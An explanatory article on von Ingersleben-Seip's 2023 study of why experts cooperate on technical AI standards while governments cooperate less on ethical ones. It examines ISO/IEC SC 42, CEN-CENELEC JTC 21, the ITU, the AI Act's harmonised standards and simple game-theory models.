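# Nora von Ingersleben-Seip on competition and cooperation in AI standard setting

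## The bodies that set AI standards and the question the article asks

In the political science article *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023), Nora von Ingersleben-Seip asks why technical experts from rival powers such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones. Von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the difference to a standard-setting organization's members, the issues they take up and the strategic "game" they play with one another.

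*Review of Policy Research* published the article online on 25 January 2023, according to Fort (2024), *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*. The article appeared in volume 40, issue 5, pages 781–810, that September. According to Leiden University's staff profile, *Nora von Ingersleben-Seip*, she is an assistant professor there and previously did postdoctoral work at the University of Amsterdam. Her doctorate is from the Technical University of Munich, with a dissertation on the European Union's changing role in governing digital technologies, the same profile states. Her Amsterdam work was partly about how and when the EU should collaborate with China on AI rules, according to The Conversation's author page, *Nora von Ingersleben-Seip*.

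This account of the article is based on its published abstract and on works that cite it. In the abstract, von Ingersleben-Seip contrasts two types of organization but names no examples. Transnational standard-setting organizations are non-governmental bodies in which experts, firms or national standards bodies from many countries write standards. International organizations have governments as members. Evidence for which real bodies fit each type has to come from elsewhere.

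### How a voluntary document comes to bind

A standard is a document of agreed requirements, definitions or methods. It may define a term, describe how to run a test, or set out what a company should do before it releases a product. Fort uses a taxonomy of five kinds: foundational and terminology standards, process and management standards, measurement standards, product testing and performance standards, and interface and networking standards. In 2024 Fort judged that most work on AI standards had so far gone into terminology, and that process and management standards were starting to follow.

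A standard is voluntary until someone with the power to require it does so. A buyer can write one into a contract, or a regulator can cite one in a rule, which is the route Fort describes. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also requires member states to use international standards as the basis for their technical regulations, as Hennessy and Mügge (2026) point out in *European standardization in flux*. A definition that a committee of engineers settles in Berlin or Seoul can therefore become law years later in a country that sent nobody to the meeting.

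The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems and leaves much of the detail to standards. The European Commission formally asks the European standards bodies to write these standards. Its request on AI, from May 2023, covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The standards bodies accept the request and draft the documents. As the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, the Commission then checks whether each finished standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities assume that it meets the matching legal requirements. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show compliance some other way.

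### Technical and ethical standards

A technical AI standard covers areas such as terminology, testing, data formats or interoperability (the ability of systems to work together). A clear example is ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, which defines AI concepts and terms.

An ethical AI standard is a shared rule or principle on the values that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy or human rights. One example is the recommendation on AI of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Hennessy and Mügge, drawing on earlier work by Stix, put the number of signatory countries at over 35. Von Ingersleben-Seip's claim leaves room for such cooperation because it is comparative: governments cooperate much less on ethics. It also matters which governments take part, and China is not a member of the OECD.

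Canayaz and Wang (2024) make the same distinction in *Crafting an AI Compass*, a study of how AI standards affect companies around the world. They found that standards for machine learning methods, programming languages, data interchange and interoperability encouraged investment, while frameworks for societal and privacy considerations discouraged it. If they are right, firms have a commercial reason to treat the two kinds differently.

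The distinction between technical and ethical questions is harder to maintain within a single document. Hennessy and Mügge class terminology as a market-driven technical problem and bias as an ethical one, yet standards committees handle both. A committee can specify how to measure whether a system makes more errors about one group of people than another, but Hennessy and Mügge think that deciding how large a gap to tolerate lies beyond the technical expertise of the people drafting the text. A standard with a "technical" title can therefore still raise ethical questions.

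### SC 42: one country, one vote

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private organizations made up of national standards bodies. Their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, has a subcommittee on AI, SC 42. SC 42 best fits the description of a transnational organization where rivals cooperate. It first met in Beijing in April 2018, under an American chair.

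Participating members of SC 42 vote on its drafts, while observing members mostly follow the work and comment. Hennessy and Mügge count 51 participating and 26 observing members as of 1 November 2025, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 and 26 a few weeks earlier, along with more than 800 individual experts. Fort notes that national delegations have equal votes. Luxembourg, which follows the committee through a national commission of 28 delegates, therefore has the same voting weight as China.

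A member proposes a topic, and the national bodies vote on whether to take it up. Experts in a working group write the draft. The national bodies comment and vote on successive versions, and ISO and IEC publish the result. The process is slow. SC 42 agreed in October 2021 to put a proposed document on unwanted bias in machine learning to its members, and the document came out in 2024. Fort considers this slowness a serious limitation for a technology that changes so fast, and adds that ISO and IEC do not choose their own agenda but respond to what their members propose. For the committee's April 2026 meeting, for example, Singapore put forward a method for testing generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts would take part in that meeting.

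ISO and IEC also get part of their income from selling standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall. At its April 2023 meeting, SC 42 backed a request to make the terminology standard free.

ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the committee's areas of work as foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications, governance, computational methods and testing, and "ethical and societal concerns". At the Beijing meeting in 2018, members passed a resolution to bring societal concerns into the programme, and the committee is now drafting ISO/IEC 22443, a guide to addressing societal concerns and ethical considerations. The most prominent venue for technical cooperation has therefore had ethics on its agenda from the start, which makes it hard to sort issues neatly by organization.

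### The IEEE and the ITU

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose Standards Association writes standards. Engineers or companies take part and vote directly, rather than through national delegations. Hennessy and Mügge say the IEEE has worked on AI standards longer than the bodies they study, including SC 42. Fort ranks it with ISO and IEC but does not consider it truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants are based in the United States.

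The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, each with one vote, although companies can join the technical work. It has run an annual AI summit and AI focus groups, which do preparatory work before formal standardization begins. According to Hennessy and Mügge, it produces more AI standards than the bodies they study. Fort, citing Sheehan and Feldgoise, reports criticism that loose procedures at the ITU let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and that several important participants, including some major American companies, dropped out. Fort concludes that ISO and IEC are the more promising place for AI standards.

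That comparison is relevant to the article's puzzle because the ITU has governments as members and deals with technical subjects. If technical issues were enough to produce cooperation, cooperation at the ITU should be easier than Fort suggests. But one critical account is thin evidence, and the ITU's large output of standards is evidence against it.

### JTC 21 and the pull of European law

The main AI standards committee in Europe is JTC 21, a joint committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC. Its members are national standards bodies, and Denmark's runs the secretariat. CEN-CENELEC (2025) reports that over 1,000 experts from more than 25 countries take part. They come from industry, universities and civil society, and many work for large technology companies.

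According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 adopts suitable international standards and also writes its own to serve European needs and underpin EU law, policies and values. SC 42 has no such role. JTC 21's standards can carry a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so its drafting choices have legal consequences.

In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had gained more votes on European standards than the bodies representing stakeholders as a whole. Its main target was ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards institute, where companies can be members in their own right. An amendment to EU law that December reserved decisions on Commission-requested standards for the representatives of national standards bodies. The Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but its officials follow the discussions, by its own account far more closely than usual.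 Civil society groups have accused big technology firms of capturing the process.

### The American and Chinese national bodies

A country's seat in ISO belongs to its national standards body, and the two rivals in the article's abstract have very different bodies. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) is a private non-profit organization. It provides SC 42's secretariat, and the committee's chair, Wael William Diab, comes from the American delegation. ISO lists his term as running to the end of 2027. The federal government works mainly through a separate Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST publishes its own AI risk framework and has a plan for which topics are ready for standards. It listed shared testing practices and incident response as urgent, and interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its outputs, as needing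 more science.

China's seat belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), part of the government. A national committee under SAC mirrors SC 42 and shares its number, SAC/TC28/SC42. Its secretariat is at the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) identifies the market regulator, the cyberspace administration and the industry ministry as key agencies in shaping China's AI policies. As of November 2024, a Chinese convener led the international SC 42's working group on computational approaches, while Americans chaired the committee and led its working group on data.

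Chinese participation in ISO goes well beyond AI. Sergio Mujica, ISO's secretary-general, told China Daily that about 99 percent of ISO's technical committees include Chinese experts and that China leads around 10 percent of them. Hennessy and Mügge describe a government that openly wants to make rules rather than follow them, but they also cite research finding that Europe and North America have more influence than China on information technology standards. China's presence on nearly every committee shows that it participates widely, but is weaker evidence of its influence over the outcomes.

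### Where the work overlaps

The Vienna Agreement links the European body CEN with the global body ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement links CENELEC with IEC. Under these agreements, a standard can go through European and global approval at the same time, or CEN and CENELEC can adopt a finished ISO or IEC standard, with or without changes. In late 2022 SC 42 set up an ad hoc group to consider which JTC 21 projects the two committees could develop jointly, and it renewed the group in April 2023. The two committees also planned a joint ballot on a series of documents about functional safety, which concerns the use of AI where a malfunction could hurt someone.

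Hennessy and Mügge counted 82 SC 42 standards, published or in development, on 1 November 2025, and 40 projects at JTC 21, 31 of them intended to support EU legislation. About 20 of the SC 42 items also appeared in the European workplan. They call their totals approximations. Newer figures come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal:

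| | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2025 (Hennessy and Mügge) | 82 in all | 40 in all |
| July 2026 (Portail Qualité) | 92: 44 published, 48 in development | 53: 18 published, 35 in development |

The rows evidently differ partly because the sources count projects in different ways. SC 42's own business plan, from September 2025, lists 40 published standards and 61 active projects, and their sum of 101 is higher than either later total. The counts of published standards are safer to compare, and they rose from 40 to 44 in about ten months.

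The bodies routinely exchange papers. The IEEE, the ITU, the OECD, UNESCO and the European Commission have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them contribute to its work without a vote. Europe and China also remain in contact. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at a standardization forum in Shanghai in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, 2026).

Rivalry is easier to see in the lists of titles, where both SC 42 and JTC 21 have documents on logging, human oversight and bias. SC 42 published a management system standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and JTC 21 followed in 2026 with its own quality management standard, written for the AI Act. Some of this duplication is unavoidable because only the European standards have to fit the wording of a European law. But a company that sells in several markets would rather follow one standard than two, and the committee whose version others copy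 makes many of the decisions for everyone else.

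## Actors, issues and games: the explanation offered

In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip uses three variables (actors, issues and "games") to explain why experts cooperate on technical standards more readily than governments do on ethical ones. She reports that her empirical analysis, which she calls preliminary, supports a role for all three.

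In the abstract, von Ingersleben-Seip names the variables but doesn't explain how each one works. Other researchers have described mechanisms that fit them, some long before anyone wrote AI standards. Their work helps readers follow the logic, but the article doesn't necessarily rely on it.

### Why shared standards matter

Von Ingersleben-Seip argues that truly global frameworks for governing AI need shared standards. She expects such frameworks to lower transaction costs, which are the costs of doing business with somebody beyond the price of the product, and to reduce the likelihood of AI systems that threaten human rights and fundamental freedoms.

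Older products provide good evidence for the argument about costs. In *Standards for global markets*, the political scientists Büthe and Mattli (2010) give the example of car safety. American and European regulators used different standards for crash-test dummies, so a company making cars or air bags had to go through at least two sets of tests. They also cite an estimate from the late 1990s that divergent national standards were costing the United States $20–40 billion in lost sales. Small firms can least afford this duplication, and according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), interoperable standards make cross-border digital trade feasible for them.

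The argument about human rights holds only if the common ethical standard has protective content and somebody applies it. A common standard can save money without being good, as almost any common paper size does. Governments that agreed on a weak text could therefore save money without protecting people.

### Experts and governments as members

The premise about actors is that experts and governments behave differently as members. Standards bodies usually require a supermajority to adopt a standard, as Büthe and Mattli note, so experts have to win broad support. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), who interviewed 50 AI standards experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, add that participants have to put their disagreements in technical terms. They think this helps keep the process from becoming too political for many kinds of standard. A diplomat in an international organization speaks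 for a state, and a concession to a rival on privacy or surveillance may be politically damaging at home whatever its technical merits.

The experts are not necessarily neutral. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli used business surveys from several countries and industries and found that rule making by technical experts is highly political. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary of the book for The Regulatory Review, they describe politics "conducted in technical language". Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees pointed out that large technology companies can place experts on several national committees at once. Since each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, a single company can influence several votes this way.

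Experts still bring interests with them, but many of those interests belong to firms that sell in many countries and so want a common standard, whichever delegation their staff sit in.

### Technical and ethical issues

The explanation assumes that parties' interests conflict less on technical issues than on ethical ones. Roberts and Ziosi use a typology from Abbott and Snidal's *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2000). Some standards make things connect, as a common railway gauge does. Companies write these with little prompting because they gain from being compatible. Other standards deal with externalities, effects such as pollution that fall on someone other than the party causing them. Companies usually write these only under pressure from regulators or customers, or out of concern for their reputation.

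Differing values and laws add to the difficulty, as the example of fairness shows. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the most favored group's. A company that hires 50 percent of its male applicants and 35 percent of its female applicants fails this test, because 35 is only 70 percent of 50. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom under its equality laws. Engineering skill cannot resolve such a conflict. In their 2021 technical report on bias, ISO and IEC avoid the problem by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and largely leaving fairness aside.

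Büthe, Djeffal and colleagues, including von Ingersleben-Seip, complicated the premise in *Governing AI* (2022). They found what seemed to be a near-global consensus on five ethical principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility and privacy. But they also noted how abstract these principles are. Countries can all endorse fairness and still disagree about the four-fifths rule, so the conflict may only appear when somebody tries to turn a principle into a requirement.

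The other complication is that Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for technical standards that make advanced AI systems connect with one another. Most of the effort has gone into making AI safer or more ethical and into bridging different countries' rules. Interviewees said that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the standard-setting process, and suggested that these companies had little incentive to learn it because their products work without such standards. Much of what counts as a technical AI standard therefore has less to do with compatibility than the premise suggests.

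### Three small games

A game here is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The three games below are illustrations with made-up payoffs, not von Ingersleben-Seip's models. Each game has two parties. Payoffs are written in pairs, with the first party's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| Game | Acting together | Not acting together | Where the parties end up |
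|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Both use A: 4, 3. Both use B: 3, 4 | Each uses a different standard: 1, 1 | A shared standard, either A or B |
| Public good | Both contribute: 1, 1 | Only the first contributes: −1, 2. Neither contributes: 0, 0 | Neither contributes |
| Conflict of values | Both use A: 4, 0. Both use B: 0, 4 | Each keeps its preferred standard: 2, 2 | Each keeps its own |

**Coordination.** Suppose that companies in two countries use different data formats, A and B. If both countries settle on A, the first gets 4 because its companies change nothing, and the second gets 3 because its companies have to adapt. The second country may resent this, but it would drop from 3 to 1 if it went back to B on its own, and the first would drop from 4 to 1 if it left A. Neither has a reason to leave, so the agreement holds without enforcement. The same reasoning applies if both settle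 on B.

Reaching an agreement is harder than keeping one. If the two countries choose simultaneously and without talking, each might pick its own favorite 60 percent of the time. With these payoffs, those are the odds at which neither can do better by changing its own. They then choose the same standard only 48 percent of the time, and each gets an average of 2.2. That is less than the 3 a country gets by adopting the other's standard, so both gain from having a committee where they can argue over which standard to adopt.

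Game theorists call this version of the coordination game the "Battle of the Sexes". Mattli and Büthe (2003) drew on it in *Setting International Standards* to study who wins and loses when standards become global. The country that moves first has an advantage, because once it has visibly committed to A, the second can do no better than follow and accept a payoff of 3. Mattli and Büthe argue that firms' chances of moving first depend heavily on how well their national standards system fits the international one.

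Von Ingersleben-Seip acknowledges that games with two parties and two options are too simple to describe real standard setting. But she also cites the political scientist Duncan Snidal's finding that adding players harms cooperation much less in a coordination game than in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating, no matter what the other does. This matters for a committee like SC 42, which has about 50 voting members.

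Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, sees a similar conflict in global communications, where he argues that states disagreed over which point on the "Pareto frontier" to choose. The frontier is the set of outcomes at which no party can gain without another losing, and both shared standards in the coordination game lie on it. Krasner explains the outcomes by the states' interests and relative power. Büthe and Mattli put less weight on economic power and more on how well a country's standard-setters provide timely information and present a single position.

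A public good is non-excludable, meaning that everyone can use it whether or not they contributed to it, and non-rivalrous, meaning that one party's use does not diminish it. Suppose that there are two countries, and that each one's contribution to an ethical standard lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises both countries' payoffs by 2. If both contribute, each gains 4 and loses 3, for a net payoff of 1. If the second country stops contributing, it still gains 2 from the first country's contribution and loses nothing, while the first is left with 2 minus 3, or −1.

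Each country does better by 1 if it holds back, whatever the other does. So neither contributes and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both contributed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and its result is off the Pareto frontier, unlike the agreements in the coordination game. Abbott and Snidal associate this structure with traditional externalities and the coordination structure with networks, and argue that the two require different mixtures of private and public governance.

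However, public goods do not always lead to free-riding. According to *Transnational Public Goods* (2001), the game depends on how individual contributions combine. Suppose the standard is worth 4 to each country if both contribute, and nothing otherwise. Contributing still costs 3, so each country comes out 1 ahead if both contribute. A country that stops contributing gets 0, not 2 as before, so neither wants to stop. This is a coordination problem, in which each country mainly needs confidence that the other will contribute.

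**Conflict of values.** Suppose A and B are rival rules on how far the state may monitor people with AI. The first country values a shared A at 4 and a shared B at 0, and the second values them the other way round. If each keeps its own rule, each gets 2. A country that adopted the other's rule would drop from 2 to 0, so neither switches.

Bargaining does not help here either. The payoffs add up to 4 in every outcome in the table, so if the first country persuaded the second to accept A, it would gain 2 and the second would lose 2. The first country therefore could not compensate the second and still come out ahead. But in the coordination game, the payoffs add up to 7 with a shared standard and 2 without one, so the countries have 5 more to divide if they agree.

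Von Ingersleben-Seip's three variables are not independent, because the issue largely determines the payoffs in the game and the membership determines whose payoffs count. A firm and its government might be playing different games over the same document.

### Free-riding or differing values?

In *Both Eyes Open*, a preprint dated 7 March 2023, about six weeks after the article came out, Bova, Di Stefano and Han dispute part of the explanation. Their main subject is regulatory markets, a proposal in which governments set AI safety targets and private regulators compete to check that companies meet them. Because such targets would involve both technical and ethical standards, *Both Eyes Open* discusses why countries have not agreed on ethical ones.

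They report that von Ingersleben-Seip attributes the failure to large differences in values between countries and to ethical standards being non-excludable and non-rivalrous, like a public good. They take up the first explanation in their main text but question the second in a footnote, writing that her data seem to fit better with countries wanting different ethical standards than with countries free-riding on the production of such standards.

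The games suggest a way to tell whether countries are free-riding or have conflicting values. Free-riding countries would want much the same text and leave the work to others, so there would be few texts, whereas countries with conflicting values would each write their own, so there would be many. Büthe and colleagues describe a "wealth of principles and guidelines" for ethical AI from companies, research institutions and public bodies. There seems to be no shortage of people willing to draft them, which favors Bova and colleagues' reading.

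Technical standards give another reason to doubt that the public-good argument alone explains the contrast. They are non-rivalrous too, since one company's use of a definition doesn't limit another's. Experts write them anyway, presumably because their employers gain from shaping the result. ISO and IEC charge for most of their texts, which makes technical standards somewhat more excludable, but that seems a small difference to base the explanation on.

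Free-riding may matter more in enforcement. Bova and colleagues expect large economies not to enforce commitments that would disadvantage them against their rivals. A country that takes on the burden of strict rules while others share the benefits is like the lone contributor in the public-good game. Two governments could therefore fully agree on an ethical standard and still fail to apply it. The public-good idea is still used for AI safety more broadly, as in Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

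The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. In the public-good game, a penalty of 1.5 for holding back would make both countries contribute, since each gains only 1 by holding back. Monitoring, shared funding and promises to contribute if others do could work in a similar way. The same penalty would not work in the conflict of values, because keeping its own rule would still leave each country with 0.5, compared with 0 for giving way. A penalty of 3 would make a shared standard stable, but one country would then have to follow a rule it values at 0.

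If values are the obstacle, negotiators might do better with a narrower standard that covers only what both sides accept. A standard worth 3 to each side would be better than the 2 each gets without an agreement. Bova and colleagues mention "clever framings" of the bargaining problem as a possible way out, but otherwise expect little change. They still see some hope for regulatory markets, because each country could set its own targets. But companies in different countries would then face different requirements, whereas their model assumes that high-quality regulators affect all companies equally.

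## Cases that test the explanation

Von Ingersleben-Seip sets out to explain a pattern in which experts handle technical issues and governments handle ethical ones. Because the actors and issues change together, the pattern alone can't show which of them produces the cooperation. Experts may be unusually good at cooperating, or technical issues such as data formats may be unusually easy to cooperate on. Her own empirical analysis is preliminary. A sharper test would need cases where experts take up ethical issues or governments take up technical ones.

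This table places real bodies where they seem to fit best:

| | Technical issues | Ethical issues |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | SC 42 on terminology and testing | SC 42 and JTC 21 on bias; the IEEE's ethics standards |
| Governments | The ITU on telecommunications and AI | The OECD's principles; UNESCO's Recommendation |

If only the actors mattered, experts would agree on bias about as easily as on vocabulary, and governments would have as much trouble with network protocols as with privacy. If only the issues mattered, experts would get stuck on bias and governments would manage protocols well enough. Games have no row or column because they depend partly on the actors and the issues, but what the parties argue about is often a clue to which game they are playing.

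The evidence is also lopsided, because governments often disagree in public while work in progress at the standards bodies is confidential, as ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes. (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which takes part in JTC 21.) Some of the experts' apparent harmony may therefore exist only because outsiders can't see their disagreements.

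### Experts on ethical issues

SC 42, which includes both the American and Chinese national bodies, published a technical report on bias in 2021. In 2024 it published ISO/IEC TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. JTC 21 approved the 2024 text for Europe. On a simple reading, rivals cooperated on an ethical issue because experts did the work, which supports the actors variable.

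Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, give a reason to discount this. The 2024 text is a technical specification, which ranks below a full standard. They argue that it avoids the contested questions of what bias is and how to correct it properly, and that a European document on data governance does the same.

The IEEE's best-known ethics standard, IEEE 7000, takes a similar approach. Published in 2021 and later adopted by ISO and IEC, it sets out a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning those values into design requirements, but it doesn't prescribe which values should take priority. SC 42 is likewise working on a template for documenting ethical issues, and JTC 21 has published a standard on the competences that professional AI ethicists need. Experts from many countries can evidently agree on how to handle ethical questions as long as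 the standard leaves the answers to others.

JTC 21's own draft bias standard, prEN 18283, has to go further because it is meant to support the AI Act. It sets requirements for assessing and treating bias. Davis and Schmidt think this should in one respect be easier than writing a global standard, since EU fundamental rights law offers guidance and the standard doesn't need worldwide consensus. But they point out that bias depends heavily on context, so a text that covers every use of AI risks being too vague to help or too rigid to suit particular uses.

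Progress has been slow. According to ETUC, the experts spent three days in Delft in January 2026 working on this draft and a related one on datasets, and hoped to send both to the European Commission by 15 June. In July, Portail Qualité still listed the bias standard as under development. The standard is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only bias that the system's provider or deployer did not intend. This leaves out part of the argument over whether an intended difference in treatment is fair.

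The delay itself is weak evidence that ethics is the obstacle. Two computer vision standards were also still working drafts in December 2025, and Commission officials blamed JTC 21's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, as the ETUC newsletter reported that month. The omissions from the documents are better evidence. Experts cooperate on bias, which supports the actors variable, but they tend to stop when they would have to choose between values, which supports the issues variable.

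A newer SC 42 project may be a harder test. *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare*, from Germany's national standards body DIN, records that a joint group with ISO's health informatics committee has been working on bias in healthcare AI since March 2026. The proposal covers models that are less accurate for certain groups and models whose effects may unfairly disadvantage them. The second category requires the committee to do more than measure errors. If its members agree on what counts as an unfair disadvantage, their agreement will support the actors variable more strongly than the 2024 specification did.

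### Officials in the experts' working groups

JTC 21 is an imperfect example of experts working alone. Two of its standard-setters told Hennessy and Mügge that Commission officials had weighed in on drafts there and in SC 42 when the texts did not fit the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge associate this involvement especially with fundamental rights. They make this claim cautiously because they had few sources and could not observe the meetings. In its statement, the Commission confirms only that officials follow the discussions and monitor the work.

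The Commission's influence over drafts is easier to document. Outside consultants normally assess whether a European standard fits the law, but the Commission has taken on that job for AI. In November 2025 it told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before the public enquiry, when national bodies vote and the public can comment. After reviewing the cybersecurity draft, it listed the improvements needed, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

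The Commission acknowledged that it became more involved because private bodies were dealing with fundamental rights. If that is typical, ethical issues bring governments into standard setting. The issue then partly determines who the actors are, which makes the variables hard to separate.

A dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management system standard, supports the issues variable more directly. JTC 21 representatives objected that the standard treats risk as operational risk to an organization, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also objected that it covers organizations and their processes, while the Act regulates products. Defining "risk", which might seem a matter of terminology, led experts on both sides to disagree about whom a standard should protect. CEN and CENELEC proposed adopting the international text anyway, without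 giving it legal effect under the Act, and JTC 21 wrote a separate quality management standard to have that effect.

The separate standard, EN 18286, then provided a small natural experiment, because different voters considered the same issue. The working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, according to the ETUC newsletter of November 2025. By the time the public enquiry closed in January 2026, the national bodies had rejected it. The draft fell short on both the number of members in favor and the population-weighted vote, and it attracted 1,288 comments. This favors the actors variable, although national standards bodies are not governments and many of the objections may have been technical.

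The setback was temporary. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to EN 18286, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

### Governments on technical issues

The ITU is the reverse case, since its members are governments but its subjects are mostly technical. The criticisms Fort repeats come from Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023). *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* describes Chinese participants who reportedly submit dozens of weak proposals to the ITU's standardization arm, ITU-T, often because their government pays a subsidy for each one. Many firms now ignore ITU-T standards or take no part in developing them.

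Sheehan and Feldgoise found much less trouble elsewhere. They read what fifteen American private-sector organizations, most of them industry associations, had told NIST about Chinese participation in international standards. One described a case of undue influence, and two more said the concern existed. The other twelve reported none, though Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge some may have kept quiet because they feared a backlash in China or an overreaction in Washington. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. Reports of Chinese participants voting as a bloc were exceptions and tended to come from organizations with governments as members, such as the ITU.

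This is probably the best evidence for the actors variable, since technical work seems to go worse where governments are the members. The Chinese subsidy can't by itself explain why ITU-T has more trouble, because it is available for proposals to international standards bodies in general. But the ITU also has looser procedures than ISO, and procedure is not one of von Ingersleben-Seip's three variables. ISO's slow and demanding process makes it hard to force through a text that others oppose. Strict rules might therefore protect technical work even in a body full of governments, and loose rules might harm it even in a body full of engineers.

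It's also doubtful that all of the ITU's disputes are technical. China has made proposals there to redesign internet protocols, including one called "New IP". In the Atlantic Council's *As the US retreats from internet governance, Europe must step up*, Konstantinos Komaitis argues that these proposals would allow more central control and make content easier to trace. He calls them technical in presentation but "unmistakably political in consequence". His article is an opinion piece about the internet, not AI. If he is right, disputes over New IP are partly about surveillance, and they support the issues variable as much as the actors variable.

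### Have governments already agreed on ethics?

Two agreements seem to contradict the claim that governments are reluctant to cooperate on ethical standards. OECD countries adopted AI principles in 2019, and all 193 UNESCO member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Both appear in *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024).

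Neither was an agreement between the United States and China. China is not in the OECD, and the United States was not in UNESCO when the Recommendation passed, having left at the end of 2018 and rejoined only in July 2023. The number 193 is therefore a misleading measure of agreement between the two rivals.

The G20 fits the explanation less well. It includes both countries, and its leaders committed to principles drawn from the OECD's. If shared principles can count as an ethical standard, the governments of rival powers endorsed one.

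The principles they endorsed were very broad. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, which every G20 member supports. They write that applying it to facial recognition means banning the technology in the EU (the final AI Act bans only some uses), while China, in the name of social stability, permits systems that recognize people's ethnicity. A principle that both policies can satisfy rules out very little. UNESCO's text has also had limited practical effect. Countries faced no penalty for doing nothing. Fewer than a quarter of the signatories had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools it proposed, according to a March 2023 UNESCO statement cited by Roberts and colleagues.

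SC 42's standards are also voluntary, so being voluntary can't by itself explain why these texts fail. A company that rejects a common data format may lose customers, whereas a government that ignores a principle of fairness loses little. This difference in payoffs supports the games variable.

However, if broad principles don't count as real cooperation, a bias specification that avoids defining bias shouldn't fully count either. Experts and governments have both agreed on ethical texts by leaving out the hardest part. By the same standard, they look more alike on ethics than the main contrast between them suggests, and the type of issue explains more of the difference in cooperation than the type of actor does.

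A smaller group of governments has agreed on a firmer text. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The United States signed, but China took no part in the negotiations. This fits the view that conflicting values are the obstacle, since the negotiators had fewer values to reconcile. But shared values don't guarantee agreement. Roberts and colleagues report that even the G7, a group of rich democracies, has disagreed about what kind of international instruments to create.

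### Rivalry in 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025 the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI, which had directed NIST to develop guidelines for safe and trustworthy systems. A new order, signed three days later, emphasized American dominance in AI, as *Aiming for AI Interoperability* recounts. The administration has since slowed or withdrawn from several international initiatives. Hennessy and Mügge nonetheless describe a continuing American commitment to standards work through ANSI and NIST. The NIST document they cite is from 2024, before the change of government, so it isn't evidence of what the new administration wants. Americans still chair SC 42 and run its secretariat, which is better evidence of a continuing commitment.

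China increased its participation in ISO from 465 committees and subcommittees in 2005 to 668 in 2021, according to Sheehan and Feldgoise. It held 69 secretariats, the sixth most, behind Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan. Ifri's *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*, a French policy brief from October 2024, describes China as seeking global leadership in AI standards. The brief recommends directing international work on these standards to established forums such as ISO and IEC, to preserve a common technical basis despite the rivalry.

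The games variable explains this fairly well. If the United States left SC 42, the other members could still write the standard, and American companies might have to accept it. Each rival has a reason to stay because the other is there. The actors variable explains it less well, since both governments treat standards as strategic and the Chinese government pays for proposals. Experts are cooperating with the state's encouragement rather than without its notice.

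SC 42 has kept working in the meantime. It met in Sydney in October 2025 and planned to update its terminology standard with terms for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. By February 2026 its members had approved a new project on the evaluation, ethical use and interoperability of large language models.

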